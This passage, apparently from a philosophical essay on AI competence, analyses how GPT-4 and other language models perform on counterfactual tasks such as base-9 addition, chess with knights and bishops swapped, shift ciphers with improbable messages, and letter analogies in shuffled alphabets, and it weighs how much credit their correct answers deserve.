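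The most promising method is to examine the mechanism. Jack Lyons (2019) proposed that the relevant type is the algorithm the thinker actually follows, together with the values of the psychological variables that affect how it runs. This resembles Sosa's division between seat and shape. On this view, scores are only evidence of which algorithm a model uses. If the model runs one column procedure that accepts any base, its competence is for addition, and its failures in base 9 are slips or signs of poor shape. If it adds in base 10 and then adjusts the answer, its competence is for base-10 addition, and adding in base 9 requires more than that competence.

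By this standard, "short" does not belong in the description. The models in *AI-rithmetic* made independent slips at the carrying threshold, which suggests that they used the same procedure for long sums as for short ones and had more chances to fail on the long ones. "Base-10" probably does belong for Gemma-2, given what Ye and colleagues found when they removed the patch. The evidence for GPT-4 is less direct, because its weights are not public and nobody outside OpenAI can repeat that experiment on it. The advantage of the common bases and the gradual recovery in base 9 both make it unlikely that GPT-4 had a single general adder, and its record on four-digit sums makes it unlikely that it had only memorized a list of answers. Base-10 addition is therefore the best-supported description of its ability, and its answer of 89 can be credited to that ability but not to a general ability to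 add.

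## Chess with knights and bishops swapped

Wu and colleagues asked models whether a short chess opening was legal, first in ordinary chess and then in a game where the knights and bishops had traded starting squares. The swap changes only the starting position. Bishops still move diagonally and knights still jump in an L, so "altered rules" is a loose description. Adding in base 9, by contrast, changes a number in the carrying rule.

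### One opening from two starting positions

Chess notation names a square by its column (a to h) and its row (1 to 8). B stands for bishop and N for knight, and a move with no capital letter is a pawn move. One opening in the test was 1. e4 e6 2. Be2 Bc5, two moves for each side.

| Move | Normal start | Knights and bishops swapped |
|---|---|---|
| White: e4 | Pawn goes from e2 to e4: legal | The same: legal |
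| Black: e6 | Pawn goes from e7 to e6: legal | The same: legal |
| White: Be2 | The bishop on f1 steps diagonally to e2, which the pawn has left: legal | The bishops stand on b1 and g1, shut in by their own pawns: illegal |
| Black: Bc5 | The bishop on f8 slides through e7 and d6 to c5: legal | The opening has already failed |

The swap also makes some illegal openings legal. In ordinary chess, 1. e4 e6 2. Ng3 Nd6 is illegal because no knight can reach g3 or d6 in one move from its starting square. After the swap it is legal, since White has a knight on f1 and Black has one on c8. Someone who knows how the pieces move can work this out from the new starting squares of the eight swapped pieces.

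### GPT-4 at the level of chance

The test had 400 openings, half of them legal only from the normal start and half only from the swapped one, so guessing would score about 50%. With chain of thought, GPT-4 got 87.8% right from the normal start and 53.6% after the swap. The other three models scored about 60% at best even in ordinary chess, so their accuracy had little room to fall before reaching chance.

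To check that GPT-4 had processed the instruction to swap the pieces, Wu and colleagues asked it where the knights and bishops started. They sampled 15 answers for each of the eight pieces, and all 120 were correct.

On a yes-or-no test, raw accuracy flatters a model. If it knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, its expected accuracy a is

a = k + (1 − k)/2, so k = 2a − 1.

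For GPT-4, k falls from about 76% to about 7%. Even the 7% may be luck, because guessing on 400 questions would give an accuracy between 45% and 55% about 95% of the time. GPT-4's lower score in base 9 was much better evidence of ability, since sums are hard to get right by guessing.

GPT-4 scored near chance after the swap, so its answers carried almost no information about which openings were legal. If it had scored 75%, k would be 50%, and one could say that it was applying the rules but making more mistakes, as a person might when keeping an unfamiliar board in mind. A score near chance doesn't support that explanation.

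The cause of GPT-4's errors is less clear. Wu and colleagues describe each opening as legal from only one of the two starting positions, so a model that ignored the swap should have scored far below 50%. But the swapped example they print, 1. e4 e6 2. Nfe2 Nc5, has knight moves that are impossible from either position. If most of the openings were like that, such a model would have rejected nearly all of them and scored about 50%. So GPT-4 may have been guessing, or it may have been judging moves by the standard board even though it could describe the swapped one.

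Poor shape seems unlikely to excuse GPT-4's failures after the swap. Giving the model room to reason with chain of thought raised its score from 73.8% to 87.8% in ordinary chess, but only from 50.0% to 53.6% with the pieces swapped. However, Wu and colleagues didn't try worked examples on this task, and those had made a large difference in base 9.

Memory is also harder to rule out than it was for long sums. There are 197,281 legal ways to play the first four single moves of ordinary chess, compared with 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, and online databases hold many games. GPT-4 could have accepted openings that resembled those in its training data and rejected the rest. Or it could have tracked the position of the pieces but always started from the normal setup, much as Gemma-2's adder always worked in base 10. Either method would score well in ordinary chess, but only the second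 would involve applying the rules.

### Legal moves and good moves

The swapped arrangement is one of the 960 starting positions of Chess960, a variant that shuffles the back row but keeps the king between the rooks and the two bishops on squares of opposite colours. Later experiments tested how models choose moves in Chess960 and on stranger boards, and the better experiments measured whether a move was legal separately from whether it was good. None repeats Wu and colleagues' task exactly, because they show the model the current board, whereas GPT-4 had to work it out from a list of moves.

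In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), a small transformer (the kind of neural network behind language models) trained only on chess reached a rating of 2054 in ordinary fast games but 1539 in Chess960. The drop is large, but a rating doesn't show whether the model had trouble with the rules or only with strategy.

In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) measured the two separately. They trained a larger transformer on about 525 million positions from ordinary games, each labelled with the move preferred by Stockfish, a very strong chess program. Their set-up did not force the model to choose legal moves. The model always chose a legal move on ordinary test positions, and did so 96.45% of the time on the 959 unfamiliar Chess960 starting positions.

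The second figure overstates how well the model handled the shuffled pieces, because 851 of the 925 legal moves it chose were pawn moves, and a pawn's first step is legal however the pieces behind it are arranged. The other 74 were knight moves. If the 34 illegal choices were all attempts to move a piece other than a pawn, the model chose a legal move only about two-thirds of the time when the shuffle mattered. Whole games are better evidence, and in those 99.36% of the model's moves were legal in Chess960, compared with 99.92% in ordinary chess. On artificial boards with up to fifteen white knights, it still chose legal moves 90.2% of the time.

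The switch to Chess960 hurt the strength of the model's play far more than its ability to make legal moves. In tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish, the model took 61% of the points and came third of six in ordinary chess, but took 36% and came fifth in Chess960. The loss of memorised openings can't fully explain the drop, because a full-strength Stockfish had played the first ten moves for each side before the Chess960 games began. On the website Lichess, the model's ratings in ordinary chess and Chess960 were almost the same, 1550 and 1571. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that this is because human opponents also lose the help of memorised openings in Chess960, but they could not control who played the model, and its opponents differed considerably between the two kinds of chess.

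How widely a model applies the rules seems to depend on its training. In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) trained small chess models on different collections of positions and tested them on checkmate puzzles. Models trained on millions of other puzzles made legal moves at least 98.5% of the time, while one trained only on positions from whole games did so 28.3% of the time. That model saw far fewer positions, about 55,000, so either the kind of position or the number could explain its failure. Although it trained only on legal moves, it did not learn rules it could use elsewhere.

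General-purpose language models lie somewhere between these cases. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) asked several models for the best move in 1,500 positions. A third of the positions came from well-known openings, a third came after ten random legal moves by each side, and a third had pieces placed at random. The table gives results for GPT-5 at two settings of reasoning effort. The last column shows how much worse the model's legal moves were, on average, than Stockfish's choice, in hundredths of a pawn.

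| Positions | Legal, minimal reasoning | Legal, moderate reasoning | Loss per legal move, moderate reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known openings | 97.0% | 100.0% | 9 |
| After random moves | 79.0% | 100.0% | 70 |
| Pieces scattered at random | 35.0% | 87.6% | 186 |

Pleiss and colleagues argue that unfamiliarity may excuse weak moves but not illegal ones. Finding good moves depends partly on experience, whereas the rules are the same in every position and checking a move against them takes a limited number of steps. A player who knows the rules should take longer on an unfamiliar board but not make more illegal moves. Pleiss and colleagues therefore treat the illegal moves as their best evidence that the models fail to generalise.

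That standard is fair, but GPT-5 with moderate reasoning comes closer to meeting it than they allow. The player to move was in check in 54% of the scattered positions but only 0.4% of the well-known openings. GPT-5 made illegal moves 21.9% of the time when it was in check and 0.9% of the time when it was not. It was weak at handling check on a cluttered board, but otherwise seems to have applied the rules quite well.

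The effect of reasoning effort also suggests that GPT-5 was in poor shape at the minimal setting. More reasoning raised it from 35.0% to 87.6% legal on the scattered boards without any instruction in the rules, so it must already have had most of the knowledge it needed. GPT-4 showed no comparable recovery on the swapped openings.

*Game Arena* (2026) ran a milder test, starting games between reasoning models from twenty popular openings, and found that the models' rankings hardly changed. All twenty positions belong to ordinary chess, so the result is little evidence either way about how models play with knights and bishops swapped.

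### What chess masters remember

People's skill at chess also depends on familiar positions. Chase and Simon (1973) reported that masters were far better than weaker players at reconstructing a position from a real game after a brief look. When the same number of pieces were placed at random, masters did no better than weaker players, so their advantage did not come from better memory in general. The usual explanation is that masters have learned to recognise thousands of small groups of pieces, known as chunks, that appear in real games but rarely on random boards.

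Later work corrected the claim that experts' advantage disappears on random positions. Gobet and Simon (1996) discuss earlier studies that found an advantage when players had longer to look, though the comparison group in a 1927 study did not play chess. According to the Psychonomic Society's *Chunks amidst the ruins of Giuoco Pianissimo*, Gobet and Simon's meta-analysis showed that experts keep a slight but robust advantage on random positions. This fits the chunk theory, because a few familiar groups of pieces will turn up on a random board by chance.

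A chess master still deserves credit for winning an ordinary game even if she remembers shuffled boards badly. Recalling a position is different from playing it, but the chunks that help her remember probably also help her see good moves. If so, part of her skill works mainly in positions like those she has studied, and her wins still manifest her competence. Defenders of the restriction view can fairly ask us to give the same credit to a model that plays ordinary chess well and Chess960 badly.

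The comparison doesn't excuse GPT-4, because a master facing a shuffled board loses some speed and insight but can still say which moves are legal. There is little direct evidence for this, since Pleiss and colleagues didn't test people on their positions. They cite an experiment by Reingold and Sheridan (2023) in which novices and experts looked for double checks, with unfamiliar letters in place of the usual piece symbols. Both groups slowed down, but their error rates stayed below 1%. That experiment changed the symbols, not the arrangement, so it supports the point only indirectly. Still, chess teachers expect a pupil who knows how a bishop moves to know it wherever the bishop stands.

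Like the master, the transformer that Mészáros and colleagues trained kept to the rules in full games of Chess960 but played worse. With knights and bishops swapped, GPT-4 lost the ability to judge legality that it had seemed to show in ordinary chess.

### A new situation or a different task

As with base 9, the question is whether swapping knights and bishops creates a new situation for an old competence, as ice does for a driver, or a different task.

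There are good reasons to call the swapped arrangement a new situation. The pieces, their moves and the aim of checkmate all stay the same. Chess players already treat the normal arrangement as one of many, since it is number 518 of the 960 starting positions in Chess960. *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025) used Stockfish to evaluate all 960 and found nothing special about the normal one, which ranks in the 37th percentile for White's initial advantage. Every game of chess also soon leaves its starting position, so anyone who can judge legality at all must be able to take a new arrangement as given.

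The argument that swapped chess is a different task from ordinary chess is based on what players have to learn. The notation "Be2" omits the square the bishop comes from, so a reader has to know the starting position, and a player could become very good at judging openings from the normal start without learning to judge any others. Opening knowledge from ordinary chess is also of little use in most Chess960 games. A person can be strong at one and mediocre at the other, and Lichess rates players separately in the two.

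Sosa ties a competence to a kind of attempt, which suggests testing whether a change to the game alters what counts as success. In Horde, another variant that Mészáros and colleagues tried, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing them all. This is a different task for Black, because checkmating the opponent is no longer possible. Their transformer came last in Horde, but that failure is weak evidence about its competence at ordinary chess. In the swapped game, a correct verdict is still one that fits the ordinary rules and the given position, so by this test the swap creates a new situation for the same task.

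That alone doesn't mean GPT-4 deserves no credit for its earlier answers, since a driver who skids on ice still deserves credit for driving well on dry roads. But ice makes a car harder to control even for someone who has mastered driving. Swapping the knights and bishops creates no such difficulty for someone who knows the rules and has just said correctly where every piece stands. An expert's weaker play in Chess960 is easier to excuse, because playing well draws on experience that the shuffled starting position makes less useful.

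Sosa's account still allows a community to value only performance from the normal starting position. People often judge good play this way, admiring masters of ordinary chess without asking about their Chess960 results. They value knowledge of the rules differently, as something that carries over to any position. GPT-4's correct verdicts in ordinary chess may manifest a competence at judging openings from the normal start, but its sharp drop in accuracy after the swap is good evidence that those verdicts did not manifest knowledge of how the pieces move.

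## Decoding ciphers when the answer is improbable

In a shift cipher, the sender moves every letter of a message forward a fixed number of places in the alphabet, and the reader moves each one back. With a shift of 13, "dog" becomes "qbt". To decode it, you count back 13 places from q to d and from t to g. Counting back from b takes you past a, so you continue from z and stop at o. If you number the letters from 0 to 25, and write c for a coded letter and k for the shift, then

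decoded letter = (c − k) mod 26.

This rule does not depend on the message's meaning, so decoding nonsense takes as many steps as decoding a sensible sentence with the same number of letters.

The base 9 and swapped chess tests changed a condition of the task. The main cipher experiments instead keep the shift, the instructions and the difficulty fixed, and change only the output probability, which is how likely the correct answer is as a piece of text, regardless of the question. If a model decodes probable messages well and improbable ones badly, an unfamiliar rule can't explain the difference.

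### How expectation enters

Language models learn mainly by predicting the next word of text from the internet. McCoy, Yao and colleagues, in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, published in 2024 after a first version in 2023, predicted from this training that models would do better when the right answer is probable text, even on tasks where probability should be irrelevant. ("Autoregression" is the technical name for next-word prediction.) Their argument uses Bayes' rule:

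P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output).

The first factor on the right is the evidence from the coded letters. The second is the prior, the probability of the output before the model takes the input into account. When the shift is known, only one message could have produced the coded text, so the first factor should be zero for every other message and the prior should make no difference. But a neural network's estimates are rarely that exact, so some wrong messages keep a little probability, and the prior then helps decide between them and the right one.

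One of GPT-4's errors shows how an improbable answer can be decoded wrongly. In a message about names that were "chanted" for security reasons, GPT-4 decoded the word as "changed". With a shift of 13, the two words become "punagrq" and "punatrq", which differ by one letter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that GPT-4's decoding of that letter favours "chanted" 3 to 1, but that "changed" is ten times as likely in such a sentence. Multiplying the odds gives 10 to 3 in favour of "changed".

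| Right word | Odds from decoding | Prior odds | Combined odds | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| changed | 3 to 1 for | 10 to 1 for | 30 to 1 for | changed |
| chanted | 3 to 1 for | 10 to 1 against | 3 to 10 | changed |

The decoding is equally good in both rows and would have given the right answer both times on its own. The prior causes an error in the second row only because the decoding is weak. If the decoding favoured the right word 100 to 1, the combined odds would be 1,000 to 1 for "changed" and 10 to 1 for "chanted", and the model would get both right.

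At the other extreme, when decoding gives no evidence for one message over another, the model's answer depends only on its prior. McCoy and colleagues found errors that look like this. When GPT-4 decoded a cipher with an unusual shift, it sometimes produced a famous quotation, and once gave lines from *Hamlet* instead of a sentence about a professor who founded a newspaper. The first version of the paper, *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), also records answers about codes and decryption, probably echoing the instructions, when the messages were about neither.

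### GPT-4 on probable and improbable sentences

McCoy and colleagues tested five models on eleven tasks. Besides shift ciphers, these included reversing a list of words, counting, sorting, multiplication, Pig Latin and giving the birthdays of public figures. They took the probable sentences from news text, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" To make improbable sentences, they replaced some words with unlikely ones and then shuffled the words, which gave sentences like "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

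GPT-4 decoded 51% of the probable sentences and 13% of the improbable ones. Its accuracy was also lower for improbable answers on other tasks, falling from 97% to 53% for reversing lists of words and from 83% to 2% for swapping each article with the word before it.

The cipher scores exaggerate how much worse the decoding became. An answer counts only when the whole sentence is right, so, as with long sums, a small drop in accuracy at each step causes a large drop in the score. In a ten-word sentence with independent errors, a score of 51% requires about 93% accuracy on each word, and a score of 13% requires about 82%. GPT-4 may well have decoded most words correctly in both conditions.

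Guessing also explains far less here than it did in chess, where a model that knew nothing could judge half the openings correctly. Nobody could guess a particular shuffled sentence about dogs and jungles. To decode even 13% of such sentences, GPT-4 must have got a great deal of information from the coded letters, so it had some ability to decode.

### Rare tasks

Task frequency, or how often a task appears in training text, is easy to confuse with output probability. People on internet forums use a shift of 13 to hide puzzle solutions and plot details. A shift of 12 is no more complex but over 100 times rarer. GPT-4 scored at least 50% on shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three most common, and below 3% on every other shift. Similarly, all five models were much better at forming a word from the first letters of a list of words than from the second letters.

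McCoy and colleagues regard Wu and colleagues' counterfactual variants as a special case of task frequency, which is fair, since base-9 arithmetic is also a rare version of a common task. A gap in accuracy between shifts of 13 and 12 could mean that a model practised one and not the other. But the gap between probable and improbable sentences appears within a single shift, so a lack of practice with the rule doesn't explain it.

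Unfamiliar text in general doesn't explain these failures either, because improbable text mattered mainly when the model had to produce it. The probability of the input had little or no effect on most tasks. The exception was the birthday task, where a model can only give an answer it has learned.

### Right words from wrong letters

McCoy and colleagues mostly asked for an answer without intermediate steps. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) had GPT-4 write out each decoded letter before giving the whole word. The seven-letter strings ranged from common words such as "mariner" to nonsense such as "xcbrouw". With a shift of 13, GPT-4 got 70% of the most probable strings right and 26% of the least probable.

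Because the letters were written out, Prabhakar and colleagues could compare them with the final answer. The table gives the results for 100 strings of each kind.

| Letters written | Final answer | Shift 4, common words | Shift 4, nonsense | Shift 13, common words | Shift 13, nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All right | Right | 19 | 7 | 15 | 7 |
| All right | Wrong | 7 | 14 | 1 | 9 |
| Some wrong | Right | 34 | 1 | 55 | 19 |
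| Some wrong | Wrong | 40 | 78 | 29 | 65 |

With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded every letter correctly for 16 common words and 16 nonsense strings. With a shift of 4, it did so for 26 common words and 21 nonsense strings. Its letter-by-letter decoding was therefore about equally good on both kinds of string, as in the invented example, and nearly all of the difference arose when it put the letters together. It might write S, T, A, Z and then answer "STAY", which corrects the answer if Z was a mistake but introduces an error if Z was right. With a shift of 4, GPT-4 changed 14 of the 21 nonsense strings it had spelled correctly.

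Most of GPT-4's right answers on common words were rescues, 34 of 53 with a shift of 4 and 55 of 70 with a shift of 13. The written letters were probably close to correct in most of these cases, since GPT-4 could not have identified the right word from a badly garbled spelling. But expecting a likely word can't explain the 19 rescued nonsense strings. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that, for the popular shift of 13, GPT-4 could also use memorised associations to go straight from coded text to answer.

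The written steps may also be an imperfect record of how a model reaches its answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes research in which removing half of a model's reasoning steps barely hurt its performance. In the cipher task, though, the steps clearly mattered. When Prabhakar and colleagues told GPT-4 to work out each letter but write an asterisk in its place, its accuracy fell to about what it was without any steps.

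Other errors suggest that GPT-4 was following a noisy procedure. Accuracy fell as the shift rose from 1 to 12, then recovered towards 25. A shift of 25 is easy to decode if you go forward one place instead of back 25, and GPT-4 seems to have used both directions. It sometimes went forward by the number of places it should have gone back, a mistake that memorising coded words would not explain.

GPT-4 was also nearly perfect when Prabhakar and colleagues replaced the letters with numbers and asked for the same arithmetic. Using numbers removes both the bias toward familiar words and the need to know each letter's place in the alphabet, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed to GPT-4's errors with letters.

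### Models trained to reason

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (October 2024) repeated some of the tests on a preview version of o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. o1's accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable. Both figures are far above GPT-4's, but the gap between them is 45 percentage points, compared with 38 for GPT-4. More reasoning improved o1's decoding but did not make its accuracy depend less on how probable the answer was.

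The effect of task frequency shrank much more. On the original tests, o1 scored about the same on common and rare variants, with 100% on first-letter acronyms and 99.9% on second-letter ones. Scores that high could hide a difference, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with *i*, o1 was substantially better at sorting the list alphabetically than in reverse alphabetical order. When the messages were less probable, it also decoded them better with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12.

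They also found that o1 used far more reasoning tokens on second-letter acronyms and on the shift of 12 than on the common variants, even where it was equally accurate. The rare variants evidently took more work. In Sosa's terms, having a generous reasoning budget resembles being in good shape, and with it o1 showed a competence that covered both variants.

Tests from 2025 found that newer models were still better at decoding ciphers when the answer was probable. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, Musawi and Lu (2025) gave GPT-4o 25 texts made of English words and 25 made of nonsense words. With a shift of 3, it decoded all of the English texts and 28% of the nonsense ones. Musawi and Lu suspect that it had memorised how some English words look in this well-known cipher. Its encoding results support this, since it encoded 64% of the English texts but only 4% of the nonsense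 ones, although a correctly encoded text looks like gibberish either way. Memory is a less likely explanation for shifts of 6 and 9, which are much rarer. GPT-4o still decoded about twice as many English texts as nonsense ones, 80% against 40% with a shift of 6 and 68% against 32% with a shift of 9.

The expectation appeared in the chains of thought of two reasoning models. QwQ-32B's reasoning repeatedly treated the decoded text as suspect because it wasn't English, and the model reached its length limit before giving an answer. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning included the same doubt on the one nonsense text that Musawi and Lu had it decode, but it eventually produced the correct answer. The doubt was reasonable because most coded messages are meaningful and the instructions didn't warn that these might not be, so a nonsensical result was some evidence of a mistake. A careful person would also have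 checked the decoding, then accepted the result if the rule had been applied correctly.

*CipherBank* (Li, Pei and colleagues, 2025) found that models often replaced a word in the message with a synonym. A model that does this has decoded enough to get the meaning and then stopped decoding letter by letter. When Li and colleagues added noise to the 40 most predictable messages, Claude 3.5's accuracy fell from 59% to 25%. But the models had to infer each cipher from three examples, so the noise may also have made the rule harder to find.

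By 2026 the leading models could do much harder cipher tasks. In *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), five of them, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos 5, found working attacks in 65% to 86% of the first-tier tasks. A model that can run code can easily decode a shift cipher. But finding an attack doesn't show whether a model still favours probable text when it decodes a message itself, and there seems to be no published test of this on the best models of late 2026.

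*Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed that GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro often made mistakes when copying long strings of two symbols. These mistakes probably didn't happen because the correct answer was improbable, since accuracy fell as the strings became more repetitive, and repetition normally makes text easier to predict. Wen and colleagues argue that models find their place by looking for a similar stretch of text, and so lose their place when many stretches look alike.

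### Reading smudged print

A person who sees "already" with the "r" smudged still reads "already", and we credit her with reading it. Her knowledge of English is part of what makes her a good reader. A model's prior could likewise be part of its competence at decoding. The prior came from training on what people write, which is why it fits most of the messages people send.

Decoding can be more accurate when it takes into account the prior, meaning how likely each word was before decoding. Suppose that decoding alone picks the right one of two words 75% of the time, and that the more likely word is correct in ten messages out of eleven. Combining decoding with the prior would raise accuracy to about 91%, so it is the better method for anyone who wants to recover the messages.

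But the second method reaches 91% by choosing the more likely word every time. The prior odds of 10 to 1 outweigh the doubtful letter's odds of 3 to 1, so that letter never changes the answer. The model would write "changed" whether the message said "changed" or "chanted". Decoding the other six letters narrows the choice to two words, and the prior alone determines which one the model writes.

The restriction view faces a problem here that it did not face in base 9. A defender might say that GPT-4 is competent to decode, but only within the range of probable messages. However, you have to decode a message to find out whether it is probable, whereas you can tell which base a sum is in before you add. If a range could be limited to cases where the expected answer is right, always giving the same answer would count as a competence. A doctor who tells every patient that they have a cold is right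 about all the patients who do, but nobody would call her competent at diagnosis within the range of colds.

A restriction to English messages would be more reasonable, because a reader often knows in advance that a message is in English. It would excuse failures on strings like "xcbrouw", but not writing "changed" for "chanted", since both are English words.

Whether expectation is part of the competence also depends on what the reader is trying to do. Models that read text from images make similar errors to GPT-4. In *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (2026), DeepSeek-OCR read the scrambled "ayreadl" as "already". In *LinguDistill* (2026), a model trained to have a stronger sense of language read "PEAEC" as "peace", while a version with a weaker one read it correctly. Someone who wants the gist of a page will usually welcome such corrections, but a historian who wants an exact transcription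 won't. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026) counts them as errors in transcripts of old Uruguayan documents. The corrections there were also inconsistent, with one model correcting the misspelling "avejas" but leaving "permamentes" unchanged.

Decoding is closer to transcription. The user wants the exact text, which might be a name or a password, so replacing the right word with a more expected one is a failure. A model's expectations can still help by prompting it to recheck an odd result, as they did for DeepSeek-R1. They cause errors when they override letters the model has already decoded correctly.

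### The fortunate match

On the opposing view, a correct answer to a probable message is partly luck. GPT-4's prior biases its answers towards common words, which helps when the right answer is a common word. Similarly, an archer whose arrows always drift a little to the left can hit the centre when the target is slightly left of where she aims. Her aim gets the arrow close, but she hits the centre only because the target happens to be on the side towards which her arrows drift.

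Comparing the model to an archer whose shots drift left is unfair if targets nearly always stand to the left, because the drift is then a useful adjustment. Training similarly adjusts a model's prior to ordinary text, so the match between the prior and the right answer is not luck across ordinary messages. But this reliability comes from inferring what someone probably wrote from partial evidence, a valuable ability, though different from applying the cipher's rule. The match is lucky only relative to the rule, because nothing in the rule makes the right answer a common word.

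### Credit in degrees

On Greco's account credit comes in degrees, and the odds suggest a way to measure the shares. Odds multiply, so their logarithms add:

log 30 = log 3 + log 10, or 3.4 ≈ 1.1 + 2.3.

By this measure, decoding contributes about a third of the support for "changed" over "chanted", and the prior contributes the rest. Decoding's contribution is negative when the written letters favour the wrong word and the answer is right only because of the prior. When a model correctly answers "chanted", all the support for that answer comes from decoding, because the prior favours "changed". The rare correct answers on improbable messages are therefore the best evidence that a model can decode.

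However, how much the prior and the decoding each explain depends on what we are asking. The prior explains most of why GPT-4 answered "changed" and not "chanted", while the decoded letters explain most of why it didn't answer "bicycle". Greco can accept this, but it means that GPT-4's credit for the answer can't be expressed as a single fraction. The prior is also as much a part of GPT-4 as its decoding is, so Greco could give the model full credit for getting the message right but only partial credit for decoding.

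Sosa's account has no such scale, but it directly addresses which competence a success manifests. A rescued answer manifests the ability to reconstruct likely messages, and it manifests decoding only to the extent that the correct letters guided the reconstruction. The credit for decoding is therefore partial, as with Sosa's quarterback, though here both contributors are abilities of one model. His account fits the cipher results better because it allows full credit for one kind of attempt and partial credit for another, and these verdicts don't change when someone asks a different question.

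The experiments also allow a rough estimate of how many correct answers decoding alone could explain. On improbable sentences the prior favors wrong answers, so a model's score there is a minimum for how often its decoding would be good enough without the prior's help. GPT-4 got 51 of every 100 probable sentences right. If its decoding is about as good on probable sentences as on improbable ones, as its written letters suggest, decoding alone would have been enough for at least 13 of those 51, or about a quarter. Under the same assumption, the figure for o1 is at least 47 of 92, or about half.

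## Letter analogies in a shuffled alphabet

GPT-4 may have got letter analogies wrong because it lacked an ability other than the one being tested, whereas in the cipher tests an ability other than decoding helped it get some answers right.

In a typical puzzle, abc changes to abd, and the solver has to work out what ijk changes to. Most people say ijl, because the last letter has moved one place along the alphabet. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed these puzzles in 1985 to study reasoning by analogy, which means finding a relation in one case and applying it to another. Strictly, they have no single correct answer. Someone who answers ijd has followed the rule "replace the last letter with d", which also fits the example. Researchers usually count only the more abstract answer, ijl, as correct.

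In the variant, the puzzle supplies its own alphabet. Several experiments used an alphabet that begins x y l k w b f z t n j r q and then continues a h v g m u o p d i c s e. If b f z t changes to b f z n, what does p d i c change to? In this alphabet, b, f, z and t are consecutive and n follows t, so the change replaces the last letter with its successor. The letters p, d, i and c are also consecutive, and s follows c, so the answer is p d i s. A solver who used the ordinary alphabet instead would write p d i d. In a harder version, the last letter moves two places, so q a h v becomes q a h m, and k w b f becomes k w b t.

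### GPT-3's success and failure

In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022; journal version 2023) gave GPT-3 letter-analogy puzzles in the ordinary alphabet. The puzzles involved replacing a letter with its successor or predecessor, extending a sequence, removing a repeated letter, correcting a letter that didn't belong, and sorting. GPT-3 did better on average than 57 university students and tended to do worse on the same kinds of puzzle as they did. It also did well on three other sorts of analogy. Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had acquired a general ability to reason by analogy without being directly trained to do so.

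Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, objected that GPT-3 might have learned the patterns from web pages that discuss such puzzles. When they combined the shuffled alphabet with two-place steps, GPT-3's accuracy fell below 10% on four of the six kinds of puzzle, while 121 students did well throughout. GPT-3 avoided such a drop only on sorting and on removing a repeated letter, which never require a letter outside the string.

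In *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) shuffled between 2 and 20 letters of the alphabet and also made up alphabets of symbols. Across all the alphabets, including the ordinary one, people got 75.3% right, GPT-3 48.8% and GPT-4 45.2%. People did about equally well in every alphabet, but the models did worse when letters were shuffled and worse still with symbols. Yet in comprehension checks, GPT-4 named the next letter correctly at least 99% of the time in every alphabet. In *Can Large Language Models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (2024), children and adults easily transferred letter analogies to unfamiliar domains, but language models did not.

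### The same model with code

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that solvers must count to find each letter's position in a shuffled alphabet, and that language models count badly. If so, GPT-4 might fail these problems even if it reasons well by analogy.

To test this, Webb and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 that could write and run short programs. They didn't tell it to use code or that positions mattered. GPT-4 alone solved 21.7% of the shuffled puzzles, and chain of thought helped only somewhat. With code, it did about as well as the 196 people who took the same test online. When they told the code-running version not to run any code, it scored 22.5%, so the code made the difference.

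They also asked GPT-4 for the interval between two letters of the shuffled alphabet, using intervals from −2 to 2. It was right 10.8% of the time. Someone who knew that range and guessed would have scored about 20%.

In a preprint with the same title, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) break down the errors GPT-4 made when using code. GPT-4 attempted 20 puzzles of each kind, half with one-place steps and half with two-place steps.

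| Kind of puzzle | Right, out of 20 | Wrong answers that fit another valid rule |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the sequence | 11 | 0 of 9 |
| Successor | 19 | 0 of 1 |
| Predecessor | 16 | 0 of 4 |
| Remove a repeated letter | 18 | 1 of 2 |
| Correct a letter | 0 | 16 of 20 |
| Sort | 6 | 6 of 14 |

That makes 70 right out of 120, or 58%. With so few puzzles, the margin of error is about nine points either way, so "as well as people" is only approximate.

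Many of the wrong answers were reasonable. In one sorting puzzle, x k l y w becomes x y l k w, and the solver has to change h r q a j in the same way. Sorting by the shuffled alphabet gives j r q a h, but the example also fits the rule "swap the second and fourth letters", which gives h a q r j. In the published article, 38% of GPT-4's errors with code followed a valid alternative rule, compared with 39% of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's experiment. Webb and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 reasoned similarly to people. The match is weaker evidence than it appears, because the two figures come from different sets of puzzles and the share depends heavily on the mix of puzzle types. In the preprint, 22 of the 23 such errors came from puzzles that involved sorting or correcting letters.

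### Is counting part of the task?

Child psychologists have long had to separate an ability from whatever else a test requires. Infants of six to nine months look towards an object when someone names it, well before they can say the word, so a test that required speech would miss what they understand. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, apply the same idea to language models. An auxiliary demand makes a task harder in a way unrelated to the ability the task is meant to measure. For example, turning a sum into a story adds an auxiliary demand, whereas using larger numbers makes the arithmetic itself harder.

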